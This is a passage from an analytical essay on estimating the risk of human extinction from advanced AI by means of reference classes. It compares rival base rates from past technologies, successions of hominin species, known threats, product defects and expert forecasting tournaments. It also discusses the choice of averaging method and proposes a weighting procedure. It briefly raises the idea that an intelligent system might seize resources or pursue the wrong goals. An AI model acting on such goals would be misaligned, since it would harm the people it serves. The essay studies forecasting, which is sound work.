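Yudkowsky uses "reference class tennis" to describe a dispute in which each side answers the other's class with one that favours its own conclusion. One example is Alexander's reply, in Astral Codex Ten, to the imagined hundred inventions. He wrote that sapient species had created a more intelligent successor about a dozen times, from *Australopithecus* to *Homo habilis*, from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus* and so on, and that the successor wiped out its predecessor each time, for a base rate of about 100%. On the Jeffreys prior, a dozen losses in a dozen cases give a 96% chance of a loss in the next case, whereas a hundred safe inventions give 0.5%.

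Alexander was making a point about method, but his class has become a common argument in its own right, so it matters that the history is much less tidy than he suggests. Fossils from Kenya indicate that *Homo habilis* and *Homo erectus* lived in the same region for perhaps half a million years, a long time for one species to take to wipe out another. The overlap also makes it less likely that *Homo erectus* simply evolved from the whole *habilis* population. Other successions may have been gradual. If a population changes slowly until anthropologists give it a new name, the old species disappears from the record without having been killed off. The figure of a dozen depends on how finely anthropologists divide species, much as a count of technologies depends on how finely they are divided.

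The Neanderthals are a better case for Alexander. They disappeared about 40,000 years ago, within a few thousand years of the main spread of modern humans into Europe. But researchers still dispute how much competition, climate and small numbers contributed, and most people outside Africa carry some Neanderthal DNA. Neanderthals were also our cousins rather than our predecessors, and their brains were as large as ours.

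A more careful reference class would include the close relatives of modern humans and count how many survived our spread. Four did not: the Neanderthals, the Denisovans and two small-bodied island species, *Homo floresiensis* and *Homo luzonensis*. Freitas-Groff counts eight living species of great ape, including humans, so seven relatives remain. The Jeffreys estimate is the number of failures plus 0.5, divided by the number of cases plus 1.

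| Class | Cases | Lost | Jeffreys estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander's successions | 12 | 12 | 96% |
| Human species that modern humans outlived | 4 | 4 | 90% |
| Those four and the seven other living great apes | 11 | 4 | 38% |

Even 38% is far above the 4.5% from the sample list. However, all eleven relatives faced the same newcomer, so they are one family of cases as defined earlier, and the effective number of independent cases may be close to one. They also did not design the newcomer, whereas people design AI systems and can test them. A critic may answer that people do not yet know how to make such designs reliable. That dispute is about how AI works, so fossil evidence cannot resolve it.

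Yudkowsky's essay contains several more classes. The LessWrong contributor taw had classed belief in a coming technological "Singularity" with other beliefs that a new world is about to arrive, and put their success rate at 0%. The economist Robin Hanson preferred a class of four jumps in growth: the appearance of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. Doubling times fell from 34 million years for brains to about 15 years for the industrial economy. Hanson extrapolated from this trend that the economy would double every week or two after the next jump. Yudkowsky offered a class of two, the origin of life and the beginning of human design, which suggests that anyone who expects business as usual will look absurdly cautious.

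Some of these classes concern different events. Taw's class is about whether a great change will come, and Hanson's is about how fast the economy will grow afterwards. An economy that doubles every two weeks could still leave people either rich or dead. Neither class gives a base rate for extinction, though people can easily slip from "the prophecy failed" to "nobody was harmed".

### Whether a class can end the argument

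Yudkowsky's main complaint was that people use a reference class as a reason to stop listening, and take any further argument as a sign of vanity or wishful thinking. He accepted this for homework. If a student has finished each of the last three assignments one or two days before the deadline, it is sensible to predict the same for the next one and ignore the student's assurance that this time will be different. Each assignment is like another ball from a barrel that has already produced many similar balls.

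He saw no such barrel for self-improving AI. In his view, past cases justify ignoring other arguments only if the new case differs from them no more than they differ from one another, and if similar forces are at work in each. A defender of the argument from survived technologies could say that AI meets the first condition, since fire, printing and genetic engineering differ so much that advanced AI may be no further from fission than fission is from printing. But that variety makes it harder to show the second, that similar forces produced every result.

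Hanson replied in the comments that he had engaged with Yudkowsky's other arguments at length and was not trying to end the discussion. He described the inside and outside views as points on a continuum, with outside views relying more on visible features, and thought people should compare the track records of the concepts they use. Yudkowsky suggested listing the events without their labels to see how much people could still infer from them. The sample list would then include people burning wood for hundreds of thousands of years and governments holding nuclear weapons for 81 years without a full-scale nuclear war. Without the word "technology" to connect these events, the fires seem to provide almost no evidence about AI, though the decades of nuclear restraint may still provide some.

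The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo proposed dropping the term "outside view" in *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021). He listed things he had heard people call the outside view, including trend extrapolation, deference to experts and a general suspicion of ideas that sound like science fiction. He guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class. Reference class forecasting earned its good reputation on questions with data, and he worried that people extend that reputation to methods that haven't earned it. He suggested calling a comparison an analogy when the sample is small or the similarity weak. By that standard the sample list is an analogy, even though one can put it into a formula.

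Two reviewers of Kokotajlo's post disagreed with the ban. One thought that people misuse many good words and that it is better to ask them what they mean. The other kept both terms because they mark a real difference between reasoning from patterns and reasoning from mechanisms. That difference is useful here, as long as nobody assumes that reasoning from patterns is more scientific.

A commenter on LessWrong's *contrarianism and reference class forecasting* proposed a simpler solution, intersecting the rival classes and using the smaller, more relevant class that results. This works when the overlap contains cases. The overlap of "powerful technologies" and "newcomers more intelligent than the existing species" contains none, so the proposal has the same problem as Venn's example of consumptive Englishmen.

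Freitas-Groff defends reference classes against Yudkowsky, but only as a starting point. He cites Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner's finding that the best forecasters usually begin with a base rate and then adjust it. He also argues that people are bad at judging very small probabilities unaided, and that claims about AI often have implications we can check in other cases. For example, if any intelligent being will tend to seize resources, intelligent animals should too. As for reference class tennis, he thinks some classes are plainly better than others, and that listing them at least shows which ones a person must rely on to reach a high or low estimate.

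That last point seems right, and it is a good reason to write the classes down. But the answer can still depend mostly on the starting estimate. An inside-view argument that multiplies the odds of extinction by ten would raise an estimate of 4% to 29%, but would raise one of 0.03% to only 0.3%. Both starting estimates come from Freitas-Groff's averages.

### Freitas-Groff's other classes

Using past inventions as the reference class, Freitas-Groff estimated an average extinction risk of 3.9% over 50 years. He also estimated the risk using four other classes. The table gives his figures for the first 50 years of superhuman AI.

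| Class | Lowest | Highest | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New intelligent species | 0 | 67% | 6.7% | 0.52% |
| Known extinction threats | 0 | 0.056% | 0.0054% | 0.00037% |
| AI systems so far | 0 | 0.10% | 0.072% | 0.14% |
| Product defects | 1 in 5 billion | 58.5% | 2.3% | 0.065% |

Some of the printed figures need correcting. The geometric mean for AI systems is higher than the highest value listed, which is impossible. That highest value was probably left over from his ten-year table, since his highest yearly figure of 0.0104% comes to about 0.10% over ten years and 0.52% over fifty. For new species, his summary gives means of 6.7% and 0.52%, but the detailed section gives 8.2% and 0.91%. Neither discrepancy changes the broad picture.

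The figures for new species start from large animals such as mammoths and giant kangaroos. Half of these species and 67% of the genera (groups of related species) died out after people arrived. Freitas-Groff considers that humans may be unusual, since he knows of no other great ape that has caused extinctions on that scale. He therefore divides the 50% by eight to get 6.25% per great ape species. Dividing by the roughly 450 primate species instead gives 0.11%. The estimate depends on which animals count as intelligent newcomers, and someone who thinks AI resembles humans rather than the average monkey should not divide.

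He also had to decide how fast an AI would act. If it acted at the speed of a biological species, it would do hardly any harm within 50 years. If the relevant measure is computation, 50 years might contain as much as all of human history. He weighted the two possibilities equally, though the record of mammoths gives no basis for that split.

The regional differences in these data bear on whether people would have time to adapt to AI. Humans seem to have eliminated 62% to 80% of large animal species in the Americas and Australia, where they arrived suddenly, but only 11% to 26% in Africa and Eurasia. The usual explanation is that animals in Africa and Eurasia had lived alongside earlier humans for much longer. Climate change probably contributed to some of the losses, so the contrast is only suggestive.

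Known extinction threats give by far the lowest figures. The class includes asteroids, exploding stars, engineered pandemics and nuclear war. Its highest estimate, for bioterrorism, is extrapolated from much smaller attacks. Freitas-Groff expects these numbers to be too low for AI, because killing everyone is hard to do by accident and easier for something that pursues goals.

The class of AI systems to date seems the most relevant, but he found it almost useless for estimating extinction risk. Few incidents in his database involved deaths, probably fewer than ten. He fitted several standard curves to extrapolate from these to eight billion deaths. A normal curve, which gives extreme events almost no probability, put the annual risk at zero, while a Pareto curve, which gives them more, put it at up to about 1 in 10,000. None of the curves passed a goodness-of-fit test.

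Rates of product defects vary widely depending on how serious an outcome must be to count. In the United States, manufacturers recall 58.5% of car models within 50 years, but only 8.2% for faults that could kill someone. Companies withdraw 1.35% of drugs over safety. Freitas-Groff estimates the chance of dying from recalled meat at about 1 in 5 billion. A fault as common in AI systems as defects are in cars would be alarming only if it could be catastrophic, and recall rates don't measure that. Recall rates also rise when a society becomes more careful.

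Freitas-Groff gave the most weight to new species, followed by known threats, and concluded that these classes support a chance of extinction by 2070 of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. This range leaves out the extremes of the individual estimates, which run from zero to 67%. He thought the classes gave some reason to doubt estimates well above 50%, since only the fate of large animals supports estimates that high, but no reason to dismiss the risk.

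His estimates of how much AI might come to control are much higher, ranging from 5% to 60%. Humans use about half of the world's land, companies and governments hold most of its assets, and some inventions have transformed society. Lowering the threshold from extinction to control means the record includes cases where the event happened, so the result depends less on the prior. It also mixes the chance that something happens with the share of resources involved, as he acknowledges, and a 20% share for AI is different from a 20% chance that people lose everything.

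### Two kinds of average

Freitas-Groff reports two overall averages for the probability of extinction within 50 years, 3.75% and 0.032%. The first is more than a hundred times the second, although both are based on the same reference classes.

The arithmetic mean is the sum of the estimates divided by their number. The geometric mean multiplies the estimates and takes a root, which averages their orders of magnitude. For 10% and 0.001%, the arithmetic mean is 5%, because the smaller number adds almost nothing to the sum. The geometric mean is 0.1%, halfway between the two on a scale where each step is a factor of ten. Freitas-Groff averages odds rather than probabilities, but this makes little difference for small risks. Because a single zero would make the geometric mean zero, he replaced zeros with the next-lowest estimate. He left them in the arithmetic mean, which explains how his geometric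 mean for AI systems could be the higher of the two.

To see how each average behaves, we can give his five classes equal weight, including past inventions, and then change the list.

| Classes averaged | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 2.6% | 0.09% |
| Without known extinction threats | 3.2% | 0.34% |
| All five and a class at 90% | 17% | 0.4% |
| All five and a class at 1 in a billion | 2.2% | 0.009% |

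Both averages give people an incentive to propose extreme reference classes. A pessimist can raise the arithmetic mean more than sixfold by adding one alarming class, such as the human species that died out, and an optimist can cut the geometric mean to a tenth by adding one reassuring class, such as new board games.

The choice of mean should depend on what the weights represent. If each weight is the probability that a particular class is the right guide, the rules of probability require the arithmetic mean. For example, a 10% chance that the right figure is 50% and a 90% chance that it is practically zero give a risk of about 5%. The geometric mean makes more sense if the classes are rough measurements of the same quantity, each wrong by some random factor. Freitas-Groff refers to an argument for using it to pool several people's forecasts. But those forecasters are answering the same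 question, whereas asteroid impacts and car recalls are different subjects. The arithmetic mean therefore seems better for reference classes, with the weight of any irrelevant class set near zero before averaging.

### Past alarms as a reference class

Advanced AI also belongs to the class of things experts have warned about. As the earlier arithmetic showed, a long run of false alarms would not by itself be evidence that AI is safe. The record is still worth checking, because people often assume that most alarms were false.

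The forecasting researchers Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong collected such a record in *Effects and Outcomes of the Global Warming Alarm* (2011). To predict how the alarm over global warming would turn out, they looked for earlier warnings of disaster that scientists, politicians and the media had endorsed. They found 71 candidates, kept the 26 that met their criteria, and concluded that the predicted harm had been minor or absent every time. With the Jeffreys prior, 26 false alarms in a row imply a 1.9% chance that the next alarm is true.

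That result depends on how Green and Armstrong coded their cases, which include asbestos, lead in petrol and CFCs. Asbestos kills many thousands of people a year, lead damaged children's brains, and governments prevented most of the ozone loss by banning CFCs. If we count just these three as true alarms, the estimate for the next alarm rises from 1.9% to 13%. The CFC case also raises a question we met in the survival count, which is how to treat a danger that people averted. If we code a warning as false because people acted on it and prevented the harm, warnings will look less reliable the better people respond to them.

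The European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2013) contains a very different count. In one chapter, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases that critics had called false alarms, and agreed that only four were, including the 1976 US vaccination campaign against swine flu. Many of the others were real risks, some still had unsettled evidence, and some had not led to any regulation.

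Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted on it and the action later proved unnecessary, so the 84 of 88 cases that did not qualify may include mistaken warnings that everyone ignored. They also started with alarms that people had called false, not with a sample of all warnings. Their count is good evidence that people call alarms false too readily, but it does not measure how often alarms are false. Green and Armstrong's 26 cases are closer to a sample of alarms, but the coding is hard to defend.

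Neither record helps much with extinction anyway. Asbestos and swine flu threatened many lives, but not everyone's.

### What forecasters say about base rates

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, AI experts rated the risk of extinction from AI about eight times higher than generalist forecasters with strong records did. Participants with low estimates often wrote that humanity has survived a great deal and that killing every last person would be extremely hard. Those with higher estimates relied more on arguments about what a very capable system with the wrong goals would do.

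*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), a later study by the institute, brought together 22 people from the two ends of this dispute. The concerned group gave a median chance of 20% that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics 0.12%. They spent weeks reading and discussing each other's arguments, but neither group changed its estimate much. Sceptics tended to treat the end of humanity as an extraordinary claim, because the world usually changes slowly. Concerned participants thought the arrival of something more intelligent than people was itself extraordinary, so past stability did little to reassure them.

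This looks like reference class tennis, even though both groups had every chance to resolve their disagreement. The institute asked them for events before 2030 that would change their minds, and expected the best single question to narrow the twenty-point gap between them by only about one percentage point. Averaging doesn't settle the disagreement either, because the arithmetic mean of the two medians is 10% and the geometric mean is about 1.5%.

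The groups' estimates were much closer on a broader question, which asked how likely AI was to cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. The sceptics gave 30% and the concerned group 40%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about timing and how bad an outcome had to be to count. Citing the sceptics' 0.12% as a verdict that AI is safe leaves out their 30% estimate on the broader question.

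In the 2022 tournament, generalist forecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. AI systems did so in July 2025. Both groups were too cautious, the generalists more so, which suggests that base rates from slower periods misled them about capabilities. But this does little to show which group to trust on extinction, because the institute found no clear relationship between accuracy on such shorter-term questions and estimates of extinction risk.

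### A procedure for using several classes

Most of the tricks in reference class tennis depend on knowing the number before choosing the class. A forecaster can prevent many of them by doing the work in a fixed order:

1. State the outcome, its threshold and the period.
2. List the classes before calculating any base rates, and invite an opponent to add some.
3. Write down what counts as a case in each class and how to code the doubtful ones.
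4. Give each class a weight, with a reason, and reserve some weight for the possibility that none of them fits.
5. Calculate the result for every reasonable way of coding the cases.
6. Publish the range, the weights and the effect of removing each class.

Suppose someone uses this procedure to estimate the chance of extinction within 50 years and gives 40% of the weight to past technologies, 30% to new intelligent species, 20% to known threats and 10% to none of these. For past technologies, the low figure comes from the whole sample list and the high figure from its three dangerous entries. For new species, the low figure is the loss of large animals averaged over all primates, and the high figure is the loss after humans arrived. The last row uses the optimistic and pessimistic values of *q* from earlier.

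| Class | Weight | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past technologies | 40% | 4.5% | 12.5% |
| New intelligent species | 30% | 0.11% | 50% |
| Known extinction threats | 20% | 0 | 0.056% |
| None of these | 10% | 1% | 30% |
| Weighted average | | 1.9% | 23% |

Readers who would choose other weights can substitute them and see how the results change. With these weights, new species account for about 15 of the 21 percentage points between the low and high results. This forecaster's estimate therefore depends much more on whether advanced AI would be more like the arrival of humans or of an average primate than on another ten entries in the list of technologies.
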